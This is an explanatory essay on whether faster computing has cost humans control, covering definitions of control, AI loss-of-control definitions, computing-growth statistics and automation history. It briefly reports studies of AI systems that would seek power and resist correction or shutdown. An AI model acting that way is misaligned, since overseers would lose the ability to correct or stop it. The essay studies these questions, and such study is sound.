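# The growth of computing speed and information processing, and whether it has cost humans control

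## What it means to be in control

Computers and networks work far faster than the people who use them. Computation has become faster and cheaper by a factor of a trillion or more since the early twentieth century. Messages travel at close to the speed of light, and machines make many decisions that clerks, traders, pilots and officials used to make. The question of whether people still decide what happens is nearly as old as the computer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, traces the worry back to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, who helped found the field.

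Much of the argument since then has lacked an agreed idea of what people would be losing. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that even writers who discuss loss of control at length rarely define control. They define being in control as being able to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not inevitable, and to achieve them reliably. A goal is a state of the world, or a set of such states, that someone wants.

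Each qualification in the definition rules something out. Nobody controls the sunrise, because the sun comes up whatever anyone does. Someone who plans to get rich by winning the lottery is not in control either, even if the ticket wins, because the win depended on luck. Chin and colleagues set no fixed thresholds for "plausible" and "reliable", leaving the standard to whoever sets the goal. An engineer may demand equipment that runs 95% of the time, while a traveller may ask only to arrive unless something extraordinary happens. The definition therefore fits almost any case, but two observers with different standards can watch the same events and disagree about whether anyone lost control.

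Older definitions mostly describe control *over* something, such as a commander's authority over subordinate units or an engineer's ability to make a machine's output follow its input. Chin and colleagues think this wording leaves out half of control, which is choosing goals. It also wrongly emphasizes command of a thing over whether people get what they need. A farmer who has perfect command of the fields and brings in a great harvest will still go hungry if they cannot cook. Similarly, people might command an AI system completely and fail to get what they need, or have little direct command of it and keep everything they care about.

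Some social theorists would reject the idea of control altogether. Watson and Brezovec (2025), whom Chin and colleagues discuss, hold that outsiders can only disturb a political system or a public debate, not command it. They recommend watching how a system behaves and shaping the conditions around it instead. Chin and colleagues reply that these methods already fit their own definition of control. The reply seems right, but it also shows that control in their sense requires much less than command.

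### Four requirements, in one heated house

Chin and colleagues list four requirements for being in control and explain most of them with a thermostat. For example, a family might want its house to stay between 18 and 22 °C all winter.

The family must be able to set that goal and change it later. The thermostat cannot do this for them, since it only holds whatever temperature someone has chosen. Being able to change the goal matters as much as being able to set it. If fuel prices double, the family may settle for 17 degrees, or heat two rooms instead of six, to protect the more important goal of paying its bills. If a landlord had locked the thermostat, the family would lack some control even in a winter when the rooms happened to stay comfortable.

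The heating must also run a working control loop, a repeated cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. The thermostat measures the air temperature, compares it with the target and switches the boiler on or off, and the next reading reflects the result. Any step can fail while the others work. A sensor beside a radiator will register a warm house while the bedrooms are cold, and a boiler with a broken pump won't heat the rooms even if the thermostat signals correctly. To decide well, a controller needs a model of what it regulates, a point that Chin and colleagues draw from a 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby. A controller that ignores how slowly radiators cool will overheat the house.

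Even a faultless loop fails if it has too few ways to respond. Ashby (1956), an English psychiatrist, set out the reason in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, a founding text of the science of control and communication in animals and machines. Ashby's term for it was the law of requisite variety. "Variety" means the number of distinguishable states a thing can take, or the logarithm of that number. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an explanation from the Principia Cybernetica project, gives the argument: if a regulator reacts in the same way to two different disturbances, two different results follow, so a regulator that is to cancel every disturbance needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances. In logarithms,

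V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

where V(E) is the variety that remains in whatever one wants to hold steady, V(D) the variety of the disturbances, V(R) the variety of the responses, and K the part that passive buffering absorbs. Suppose the weather and the family's habits confront the house with 16 distinguishable conditions, the boiler has four settings, and the walls absorb nothing. In base-2 logarithms the remainder is 4 − 2 = 2, so the house will show at least four different indoor temperatures, however cleverly the thermostat picks among the settings. Eight settings would bring the minimum down to two, and so would insulation that halved the number of conditions reaching the rooms. The law gives only a floor. A boiler with sixteen settings can still run on the wrong one.

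Chin and colleagues extend the idea to include strength and timing. In a blizzard, the boiler may run at full power while the house keeps getting colder. A thermostat that took one reading a day would miss a cold night, however powerful the boiler. They also distinguish what a system could do from what it will do. If an owner caps the boiler to save fuel, it will produce less heat than it could. The speed of computers matters because of timing. A person who needs seconds to react can't respond adequately to events that take milliseconds, and Wiener based an early warning about machines on that mismatch.

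Lastly, the goals of the parts must agree with the goal of the whole. An air conditioner set to 19 degrees and a boiler set to 21 will work against each other, even though each is working correctly. Agreement is harder to secure when the parts are people, because people set their own goals. Chin and colleagues give the example of a delivery company. A driver's goal of learning the guitar does not matter to the company, because it does not conflict with the company's goals. Theft and lateness do matter, and the company can require drivers to follow a fixed route to prevent them. But rules that align the parts often remove variety that the whole will need. A driver who must stay on the route, for example, cannot go around a closed road.

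### Whose control, and of which goal

A claim about control is incomplete unless it specifies who has control and for what goal. If a trucking company's driver takes a loaded truck across the state line and keeps the cargo, the driver is in control throughout, but the company has lost control of that delivery.

The holder of control may be a person, an organisation or humanity as a whole. Humanity fits this description less easily because it has no central authority and its goals emerge from billions of separate choices. Even so, it has run something like a control loop at least once. Scientists noticed that the ozone layer was thinning, governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, and the layer began a gradual recovery. One holder can gain control at another's expense. A government that uses AI to restrict what citizens may say takes control from them, without any machine gaining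 control. Holders can also lose control without anyone gaining it. If many firms rely on the same few AI suppliers, one failure can stop them all at once.

Goals also come in levels. Chin and colleagues rank them from day-to-day operations through tactics and strategy up to ideals, which are the reasons for all the others. A failure at a lower level need not defeat the goals above it, and their best example is the *Titanic*. If the iceberg had opened only four watertight compartments, the crew could probably still have brought the ship to New York. It opened five, and the ship sank. Even then, enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation would probably have brought everyone to New York, late and cold. They would have lost their luggage but kept the goals that mattered most to them. Whether a failure at one level defeats the goals above it depends on the reserves available, such as lifeboats,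 a replacement truck or a later flight.

Control can also be lost at the top while the lower levels run smoothly. Chin and colleagues mention research communities whose goal gradually shifts from good research to many publications. Each researcher meets the year's target, but the field fills up with results that nobody can reproduce. This pattern is the harder of the two to notice because every task succeeds.

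### Delegation and loss

Nobody controls everything directly, and trying to can backfire. A shepherd with a dog moves the flock without steering each sheep. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci calls this a control paradox, in which people often have to give up control over smaller goals to keep control over a larger one. For example, a manager who wants good ideas from specialists stops dictating how they work.

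A machine doing what a person used to do does not by itself show that people have lost control. People who delegate a task or a decision hand it over but keep the power to take it back. Most people today can't light a fire by rubbing sticks together, but they can light one more easily than their ancestors could because they can buy matches. Chin and colleagues consider delegation harmless when the delegate is reliable and the abandoned skill matters only in a few situations. Either condition can fail without anyone noticing at the time.

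The payments company Klarna shows how close delegation can be to a loss of control. In 2024 it reported that an AI assistant had held 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month and settled routine queries in under two minutes, compared with eleven for human agents. The company let its workforce shrink. Service then worsened, especially in unusual cases, and the chief executive conceded that the cuts had gone too far and began to hire again. This was delegation, though clumsy, because Klarna noticed the trouble and could still find people to do the work. If there had been no trained staff left to hire, the same decision would have led to a loss of control, yet it would have looked no different on the day Klarna made it.

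In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) define control by who has authority. They write about "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons, and want people to keep the power to define goals and make the final decisions about life and justice. They think an AI system can take over routine work such as data entry entirely, may make proposals in content moderation while people supervise, and should only assist with surgical robots and weapons. Liu and Xu observe that as machines took over carrying out tasks, people moved from operating the machines to supervising them. In the terms used above, this shifts human control to a higher level without abolishing it.

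They also require that human choices shape the outcome, and this condition matters more than the tiers. A physician who disputes an AI diagnosis, for example, must be able to change it and have the change take effect. A right to overrule gives no control if the software blocks it or nobody has time to use it. Titles and job descriptions are therefore poor evidence of control. A better test of whether people have delegated a decision or lost it is whether they could notice, stop, reverse and redirect what the machine did.

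### The broad and the narrow sense of "loss of control"

Chin and colleagues argue that people and groups can lose some control through AI far below superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly surpasses human ability, and that the potential for such losses has existed for a long time. They consider loss of control in general commonplace, as when people miss trains, companies damage goods, or governments lose elections.

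The claim follows largely from the definition, so it does not show that machines have long been taking over. The examples are also looser than the definition, which requires reliable achievement. A traveller who misses one train in a hundred is still in control of getting to work. More usefully, Chin and colleagues then shift attention from whether control fails to whether the failure dies away or spreads.

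The literature on AI risk uses the narrow sense. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, loss of control means that one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. The report treats such scenarios as hypothetical and distinguishes them from AI systems' present misbehaviour. It also excludes what it calls passive loss, in which people come to rely on AI so heavily that their own control declines. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this definition because emergency planners need a short list of events to treat as emergencies. That is a good reason to define the term narrowly, but it doesn't mean the excluded cases are less serious.

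In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) narrow the meaning of control in another way. They take the developer's viewpoint, defining loss of control as no longer being able to predict or steer a system reliably, and examine only systems that would seek power and resist correction. They graded 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025 and judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a rating of the quality of the evidence and not a probability. They excluded decisions that people voluntarily hand to AI, so their verdict, even if correct, doesn't establish whether markets or government offices have given up control.

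Other definitions fall in between. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and does not require the loss to be permanent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes in its definition AI systems that undermine control, people who deliberately release highly autonomous systems, and a gradual growth of AI influence over the economy, culture and government. An AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called the term "poorly defined to date".

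Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, looked to older industries for a definition of "loss of control" and found none they could use. In aviation the phrase can mean an aircraft leaving its flight path, and in cybersecurity it can mean unauthorised access to personal data. They instead propose three degrees, based on how much harm an event does and how hard it is to interrupt. A "deviation" is easy to contain, a "bounded" loss is grave and difficult to contain but not impossible, and a "strict" loss is permanent and as severe as human extinction. The scale helps with AI accidents but is less useful for slow change, because Stix and colleagues exclude gradual human disempowerment as too uncertain.

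Whether faster computation has caused people to lose control therefore depends on whether the term is used narrowly or broadly. Suppose a heating company's software locked a thousand families out of their thermostats for a winter. In the narrow sense, this would not be a loss of control, because no AI system had escaped everyone's control. In the broad sense, the families would have lost control of a goal they cared about, though the company might have kept control of all its own goals. One would still need to ask how long the lockout lasted and who could have ended it.

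## The growth of computing, storage and communication

People have to respond to a machine in time to control it, so any claim that machines have become too fast for people to control needs figures for their speed. Those figures vary enormously depending on what is measured. Computers do trillions of times as much arithmetic per second as a clerk with a pencil, and their combined capacity is still growing quickly. But an ordinary processor's clock speed is about the same as it was in 2005, and a message takes about as long to cross the Atlantic as it did in 1988.

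### Clerks, adding machines and computers on one scale

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) compares how quickly 253 devices, from early calculators to the personal computers of 2006, perform standard calculations. One unit of computing power is the speed of a person who, working by hand, can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply two in 80 seconds, so a machine a thousand times as fast has a thousand units.

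No single test suits all these machines. An adding machine of 1900 cannot run a chess program, and nobody today chooses a computer by how fast it adds. Nordhaus therefore linked several tests into a chain: addition times for the oldest devices, formulas that combine arithmetic speed with memory for the middle of the twentieth century, and suites of real programs for recent machines. One of the formulas, by the roboticist Hans Moravec, defines power as the information a machine delivers per second:

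power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length ÷ 2] ÷ [(7 × addition time + multiplication time) ÷ 8]

The numerator is the information in one operation. The denominator is the average time per operation, assuming seven additions for each multiplication. For the person working by hand, that average is (7 × 7 + 80) ÷ 8, or about 16 seconds.

Errors can build up over a long chain of tests, so Nordhaus checked his index against the original task. A colleague had a Dell computer do 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions, and the times implied that it was 470 billion times as powerful as hand calculation. The chained index had given 410 billion for the same machine, a small difference on a scale this long. The figures for early machines are less certain, because estimates for some of them differ by a factor of three and speed depended heavily on the user. In a Tokyo contest in 1946, a Japanese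 abacus champion added sets of 50 numbers in 75 seconds on average, while the US Army's most expert operator of an electric calculator in Japan needed 120.

The medians that Nordhaus gives for each period show how late the great gains came:

| Period | Computing power of the median device (hand calculation = 1) | Cost of what a person calculates by hand in 278 hours (2006 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
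| Hand calculation | 1 | 458 |
| Late 19th century | 6.5 | 146 |
| 1900–1939 | 18 | 92 |
| 1940s | 1,670 | 26 |
| 1950s | 118,000 | 76 |
| 1960s | 2.9 million | 0.034 |
| 1970s | 75 million | 0.0006 |
| 1980s | 150 million | 0.00005 |
| 1990s | 40 billion | 0.00000002 |
| 2000–2006 | 839 billion | 0.0000000001 |

Before the Second World War, the best machines were only 10 to 100 times as fast as hand calculation, and computing improved by about 3% a year, roughly in step with the rest of the economy. A statistical test puts the break in this trend at 1944, although the data can't distinguish that year from those around it. By 2006, computers were about 2 trillion times as fast as hand calculation, and the cost of a calculation, after inflation, had fallen by a factor of 7 trillion. Relative to the price of an hour's labour, it had fallen by a factor of 73 trillion, because real wages had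 risen about tenfold. Nordhaus gives a range of 1.7 to 76 trillion, depending on the standard. The wage-based figure is the most relevant to why people handed over so much work, because an employer choosing between a clerk and a machine compares the cost of computing with wages.

*The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus, 2001), an earlier version of the study, estimated that computer power grew 55% a year between 1940 and 2001. At that rate, it doubles about every 1.6 years (ln 2 ÷ ln 1.55 = 0.693 ÷ 0.438) and grows by a factor of about 400 billion over 61 years. The 2007 article gives a logarithmic rate of 45% a year since 1945. This corresponds to ordinary growth of about 57% a year (e^0.45 ≈ 1.57), which is close to the earlier estimate.

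The price of computing has fallen far faster than that of any other product. The price of electricity fell by 6% a year relative to wages in its first half-century, while the price of computing power fell by 47% a year in the six decades after the Second World War. Nordhaus also estimated how much machine calculation Americans had for each hour they worked. In 1900 it was about a thousandth of what a person could do by hand, by the middle of the century it was about equal, and by 2005 it was a trillion times as much. He cautions that welfare did not rise in proportion, because people put calculation to less valuable uses as it became cheaper. The same caution applies to control, because a trillionfold increase in calculation does not mean that machines make a trillion times as many important decisions.

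### Four quantities behind the word "speed"

People use "speed" loosely for four things: the time one operation takes, the number of operations per second (throughput), the cost of each operation, and the energy each one uses. For example, an office of a hundred clerks can add up a hundred columns of figures in the time one clerk takes to add up one. The office has a hundred times the throughput, but each column takes just as long. Lower wages would reduce the cost per column, and a more efficient stove would reduce the energy used per column, but neither would make the clerks add faster.

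Real machines also improve in one respect without improving in others. In the table, the median machine of the 1950s was 70 times as fast as the median machine of the 1940s, but the same calculation cost three times as much. In the 1980s, when personal computers spread, median computing power only doubled, while the cost of a calculation fell by a factor of 12.

Each quantity affects control differently. The time per operation limits how quickly a single control loop can react. Throughput limits how many loops a machine can run at once, or how many people it can monitor. Cost determines who can afford to run such machines. Energy use determines whether a small device can run on a battery and whether the local grid can supply a large one.

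The fastest machine on the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, shows that these quantities have changed at very different rates. According to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), the Chinese system LineShine sustains 2.198 exaflops, or about 2.2 billion billion operations per second on numbers with a fractional part. Its processors run at 1.55 gigahertz, or 1.55 billion clock ticks per second. A desktop chip that Nordhaus priced at $218 in 2005 ran almost twice as fast, at 3 gigahertz. LineShine makes up for its slower clock with 13.8 million processor cores, each a small computer that completes about 100 operations per tick. It performs 52 billion operations per joule of energy, or one for about every 19 trillionths of a joule, but the whole machine still draws 42 megawatts.

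### Why clock rates levelled off

For decades chipmakers made transistors smaller, which let them fit more on a chip and run them faster. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of transistors on a chip had been doubling every year. He later slowed his forecast, and Moore's law is now usually stated as a doubling about every two years. The law covers only the number of transistors. A separate regularity, called Dennard scaling after Robert Dennard of IBM, allowed smaller transistors to run faster without overheating.

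The power a transistor uses in switching is proportional to C × V² × f, where C is its capacitance (roughly, the charge it must move for a given voltage), V the voltage and f the clock rate. If engineers shrink a transistor's length and width to 0.7 of their former size, twice as many fit in the same area. Capacitance falls to 0.7 of its former value, the voltage can fall by the same factor, and the clock can run 1/0.7, or 1.43, times as fast. Each transistor then uses about half as much power as before (0.7 × 0.49 × 1.43), so a chip of the same size runs no hotter, even with twice as many transistors and a 43% faster clock.

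This stopped working around 2004. Designers could no longer lower the voltage with each generation, because below a certain voltage transistors leak current even when they are off. If V stays the same, the calculation becomes 0.7 × 1 × 1.43 = 1. Each transistor then uses as much power as before, but twice as many fit in the same area, so the chip gives off twice the heat per square millimetre. Designers instead held the clock rate roughly steady and used the extra transistors for more cores. In June 2026, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), the average supercomputer on the list had 305,404 cores, up from 270,522 six months earlier.

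Extra cores speed up only work that can be split into independent parts. A bank can check a million payments on a million cores, because no payment has to wait for another. A second core does not speed up a calculation in which each step needs the result of the one before.

In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) extended Nordhaus's series to 2022 and found the same split. They used an industry benchmark that measures both how long a processor takes to finish one task and how many tasks it completes in a given time. Single-task scores began to improve more slowly after 2005, while many-task scores kept improving at their old pace until about 2015. Between 2000 and 2022, the cost of computation fell almost a thousandfold by the many-task measure but only a little more than tenfold by the single-task measure.

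Coyle and Hampton's averages across all four measures show that the fall in computing costs slowed markedly. Costs fell by about 36% a year from 2000 to 2005, 19% a year over the next decade, and 3% a year from 2015 to 2022 (converted from the paper's base-ten logarithms). The last figure exaggerates the slowdown. Costs still fell by 9 to 11% a year on the many-task measures, but the average was held down by the cost of single tasks on fractional numbers, which rose by about 15% a year. Coyle and Hampton suspect that demand for AI hardware and, from 2020, pandemic shortages caused this rise.

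Their main figures also cover only general-purpose processors. Graphics processing units (GPUs), first made to draw images for games, do many simple calculations at once, which suits AI. The cost per operation on GPUs fell by about 28% a year before 2015 and 17% a year afterwards. For computing as a whole after 2015, Coyle and Hampton calculate a fall of about 4% a year if they assume that GPUs did a small share of it, and about 17% if they assume that this share reached half by the end of the period.

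### The series in 2026

Supercomputers have kept improving for longer than single processors. The fastest machine performed 59.7 billion operations per second in June 1993 and 280,600 billion in November 2006, a rise of 87% a year. From then to LineShine, growth slowed to about 57% a year, which still doubles speed about every 18 months.

The November 2026 edition of the TOP500 has the same top ten as the June edition and only 27 new systems, the fewest ever. The combined performance of all 500 machines rose by 4.4% in six months, to 19.57 exaflops, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). The article attributes the slowdown to hardware now going to AI data centres, most of which never appear in the ranking. The list has therefore become a poor guide to the world's computing power.

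The computing power of AI chips sold has grown much faster. The research group Epoch AI estimates how many are sold from company accounts and shipments. According to its *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Epoch AI estimates that it grew at a rate of roughly six times a year in 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared.

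Epoch AI found that the total raw computing power of all AI chips sold to date was 2.6 times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. Its estimate of how many requests those chips could serve at once when AI agents work through long tasks was 4.6 times as high. This capacity depends heavily on memory and on how fast chips exchange data. A Russian-language account, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), reports that one leading chip reached only about half its calculated throughput in a test with a real model, so the figure of 4.6 is best read as growth in potential capacity. According to the same account, Epoch expects slower growth as the newest chips bring smaller gains.

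The world's total AI computing power is harder to estimate. Epoch AI measures it in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. The figure of 15 million that people still quote dates from January, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). By November, the 96 largest known data centres alone had the equivalent of 15.8 million H100s, according to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026). The sites tracked in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* in September held an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. If that share still roughly holds, the world total is about 35 million H100 equivalents. Projecting January's figure forward at a growth rate of 2.6 times a year gives nearly the same number.

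One H100 performs about a thousand trillion operations per second, so 35 million of them could perform about 3.5 × 10²² per second. These operations use short, imprecise numbers, which suffice for AI but not for most scientific simulation, so the total is not comparable with the TOP500 figures. On a test that allows less precise arithmetic, LineShine scores 3.6 times as high as it does in the TOP500, and the second-ranked machine, El Capitan in California, scores 9.2 times as high.

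The computation used to train a single leading AI model has grown faster still. Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?* gives 2.3 × 10²¹ operations for OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 (2023), about 9,000 times as much. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites an Epoch estimate that training computation for the leading language models has grown about five times a year since 2020. In a breakdown of models since 2018, the number of chips per training run grew 1.7 times a year, the length of the runs 1.5 times, and the speed of each chip 1.4 times. Most of the growth therefore came from companies choosing to buy more hardware and run it for longer, rather than from better chips. Capability does not increase in proportion to the extra computation.

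Heffernan also reports, citing Epoch, that the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen by 49% a year since 2023. The cost of a given level of performance has therefore fallen by about a third each year, close to the rate that Coyle and Hampton found for ordinary processors in the early 2000s. The comparison is loose because the chips and the arithmetic differ, but it suggests that the slowdown of the late 2010s did not extend to the chips that matter most for AI.

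### How much the world stores, sends and computes

A control loop needs computation, but it also needs incoming information and often stored records. Martin Hilbert and Priscila López published the first thorough attempt to measure the world's computation, communication and storage in *Science* in 2011. Their longer account of the methods, *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute* (Hilbert and López, 2012), describes an inventory of 60 technologies between 1986 and 2007, including books, vinyl records, hard disks, television, post, mobile phones and pocket calculators. They drew on more than 1,100 sources.

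For each technology, they multiplied the number of devices in the world by the performance of each device and added up the results. They measured storage as what all devices could hold if full, and computation as what all computers could do if they ran nonstop. For communication, they counted only what people or machines actually sent. To compare different kinds of information, such as photographs and phone calls, they converted everything into the number of bits it would occupy under the best compression available in 2007. Without this conversion, their totals would have missed the growth due to better compression, which by 2007 let the same telecommunications equipment carry about three times as much information as in 1986.

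*How Much Information Is There in the World?* (2011), USC's summary of the *Science* article, gives the world totals for 2007. People could store 295 exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Broadcasters sent 1,900 exabytes that year, equivalent to 174 newspapers per person per day. Two-way channels such as telephones and the internet carried 65 exabytes, equivalent to six newspapers per person per day. General-purpose computers could execute 6.4 × 10¹⁸ instructions per second.

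General-purpose computing capacity grew by 58% a year, doubling about every 18 months. Two-way telecommunication grew by 28% a year (doubling in about 34 months), storage by 23% (40 months) and broadcasting by 6% (12 years). With slightly revised data, Hilbert and López later put the rates at 61%, 28%, 25% and 7%. The capacity to process information thus grew much faster than the supply of information, while people's capacity to read and listen presumably did not grow.

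Telecommunication grew much faster late in the two decades than the average suggests. Hilbert (2014), in *How much of the global information and communication explosion is driven by …*, broke the same data into shorter periods and found growth of 8% a year from 1986 to 1993 but 56% a year from 2000 to 2007, when broadband spread. He also separated the number of devices from their quality, which shows that counts of computers or phones miss most of the growth. The number of general-purpose computers grew by 8% a year and the power of each by 49%, for total growth of 61% a year (1.08 × 1.49). The number of storage devices stopped rising around 2000, at 22 or 23 per person, but total storage still grew by 28% a year.

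Machines' share of the world's computation is a bad measure of their share of decisions. According to the inventory, general-purpose computers, the kind that people direct, had 41% of the world's computing capacity in 1986. By 2007 they had 3%, and the rest belonged to chips embedded in other devices. Hilbert and López conclude that computers can process far more information among themselves than people can process with them. But most of that embedded capacity was in graphics processors, which refreshed the pictures on people's screens. That work takes a great deal of arithmetic but decides nothing important.

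Graphics processors are now also used for AI. Across all kinds of chips, the 2007 inventory came to about 2 × 10²⁰ instructions per second. The rough total above for AI chips in late 2026 is about 175 times as large, although it counts low-precision operations, which are not quite the same as instructions.

### Message delay and its physical limit

Until the telegraph, a message usually travelled no faster than the person or ship that carried it. Under sail, news took weeks to cross the Atlantic. British and American troops fought the Battle of New Orleans in January 1815, two weeks after negotiators in Ghent signed a peace treaty. Neither government could have reached its army in time to stop the battle. By the middle of the century, steamships had cut the crossing to about ten days.

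The first transatlantic telegraph cable opened in 1858 and failed within weeks. Queen Victoria's 98-word greeting to President Buchanan took about 16 hours to transmit. A lasting cable followed in 1866 and carried around eight words a minute, so a 20-word message took two and a half minutes, not counting handling by clerks at either end. A ship took about ten days to carry the same message, so the cable cut the delay by a factor of almost 6,000.

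Those slow early cables show that the delay of a message has separate parts:

delay = distance ÷ signal speed + message length ÷ bandwidth + waiting along the way

Bandwidth is the number of bits a link can carry per second. On the telegraph, nearly all the delay came from low bandwidth, because operators had to send each message letter by letter. A modern link sends a short message in a few millionths of a second, so almost all the delay comes from the distance the signal has to travel.

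London lies about 5,600 km from New York. Light in glass fibre travels at about 210,000 km per second, 70% of its speed in a vacuum, so a signal takes about 27 milliseconds to make the trip and about 53 to go there and back. Real cables follow a nearly straight route. One that Hibernia Networks opened in 2015, largely to save financial traders a few milliseconds, had a round trip of just under 59. Radio links and hollow-core fibres can carry signals at nearly the full speed of light, which would cut the one-way trip to about 19 milliseconds. No known physics allows a faster signal along that route. After the 6,000-fold gain of 1866, engineers can remove less than a third of the 27-millisecond delay.

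Bandwidth, unlike delay, has no limit in sight. The first transatlantic fibre cable, in 1988, carried 280 million bits per second. The newest carry hundreds of trillions, around a million times as much. Engineers can increase capacity further by sending more colours of light down each fibre, putting more fibres in each cable and laying more cables. The delay has stayed nearly the same because the signal still has to cross the same distance.

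Light travels only 10 cm between ticks of a 3-gigahertz clock, so a core that needs data from the other end of a large computer has to wait many ticks for it. If a 3-gigahertz chip in London sends a request to New York, it goes through 160 million ticks before a reply can arrive, and far more if a person has to read the request first. When fractions of a second matter, engineers therefore place the computer next to whatever it controls and let it act without waiting for a reply from far away.

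## How much work and how many decisions machines have taken over

Engineers let machines act on their own long before there were computers. *History and future of human-automation interaction*, by Janssen, Donker and colleagues, quotes an encyclopedia that defines automation as applying machines to tasks that people once did or, increasingly, to tasks that would otherwise be impossible. Because machines now do much work that people never did, it is hard to measure how much they have taken over. People also stop noticing automation they are used to. In the 1970s and 1980s, about 25 papers in the journal the paper reviewed dealt with automated psychological tests, but hardly anyone today would call an online survey automation. Tracing what people handed over and what they kept at each stage is easier than measuring the total.

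### From steam valves to software

In 1788 James Watt fitted a governor to a steam engine. Its two weighted arms spun with the engine and swung outward as it sped up, and a linkage then partly closed the steam valve. The attendant still lit the fire and started the engine, but no longer had to keep adjusting the valve. Most of the engine fits Liu and Xu's description of Industrial Revolution machines as extensions of human limbs, under people's direct and absolute command, but the governor moved the valve without a command from anyone.

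Machines took over part of the work of heating buildings in two steps. In 1883 Warren Johnson, a teacher in Wisconsin, patented a thermostat that signalled to the basement when a room grew too warm or too cold, so that the janitor could adjust the furnace. Two years later Albert Butz of Minneapolis invented a regulator that moved the furnace's air damper automatically, though people still chose the temperature and shovelled the coal.

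Almon Strowger, a Kansas City undertaker, patented an automatic telephone exchange in 1891, reputedly because he suspected an operator of sending his customers' calls to a rival. The first opened in La Porte, Indiana, the next year. Callers still decided whom to ring, and an operator could no longer interfere. The last hand-cranked exchange in the United States, in Bryant Pond, Maine, closed in 1983. Push-button lifts existed by about 1900, but many large buildings kept attendants into the 1950s. In both cases the machine took over an employee's work and gave the customer more direct control.

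Unlike a governor, which repeats one response, a programmed machine follows a sequence that people can change. Joseph Marie Jacquard's loom of 1804 read its pattern from punched cards. In 1961 the first industrial robot, Unimate, began lifting hot castings out of a machine at a General Motors plant in New Jersey. Liu and Xu explain that at this stage engineers wrote the sequence in advance, while operators watched the machine and could override it. People also had to arrange the factory around the robot, because it could not adjust to a part that was in the wrong place.

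Machines also took over some calculation and record-keeping. Herman Hollerith's machines counted punched cards for the US census of 1890, and in 1951 the British catering company J. Lyons began using a computer to value its bakeries' output. Clerks still collected the facts and punched the cards, and managers decided what to do about the totals.

Soon computers began to act on their own results. In 1959 Texaco let one read the instruments and set the controls of a processing unit at its refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, while operators stood by to take over. Around the same time, the firm Fair, Isaac began selling credit-scoring systems, which added up points given for facts about an applicant. The lender chose the passing score and loan officers handled borderline cases, but the score alone decided the rest. Programs that act on their own results now also do much of the trading on stock exchanges.

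In all these systems, someone had specified the response beforehand. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, contrasts such fixed automation, including lifts and factory lines, with AI systems, which learn their behaviour and can be unpredictable. Xu adds that older machines only carry out people's instructions, while AI systems can also start things themselves. This contrast is weaker, since a thermostat can start a boiler while everyone is asleep. The new feature of AI systems is that nobody specified their responses in advance.

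People can now hand over open-ended tasks to machines. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes this change at the company, which makes the AI model Claude. Its staff wrote their own code until 2023, then copied short pieces from chatbots, and from 2025 gave whole files to AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. They now hand over hours of work at a time, supplying the goal but not necessarily the method.

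In one Anthropic project, AI agents researched how well a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. They tried to close the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, though the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents designed every experiment.

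### Ten levels of automation, and a revision

The best-known scale for such arrangements came from the deep sea. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at MIT, published it in 1978 in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. An undersea vehicle without a cable has to receive its orders by sound, which travels about 1.5 km per second in seawater. An operator 3 km above it therefore waits four seconds for a reply and cannot steer it moment by moment. Sheridan called the alternative supervisory control: the machine does the work, and a person watches and steps in when needed. The scale has ten levels, given here in simplified form:

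| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help, so the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Lists the options |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
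| 9 | Acts, and decides whether to inform the person |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

The step from level 5 to level 6 is larger than it looks, because a level 6 machine goes ahead even if the supervisor is asleep or busy with other alerts, while a level 5 machine waits for a response.

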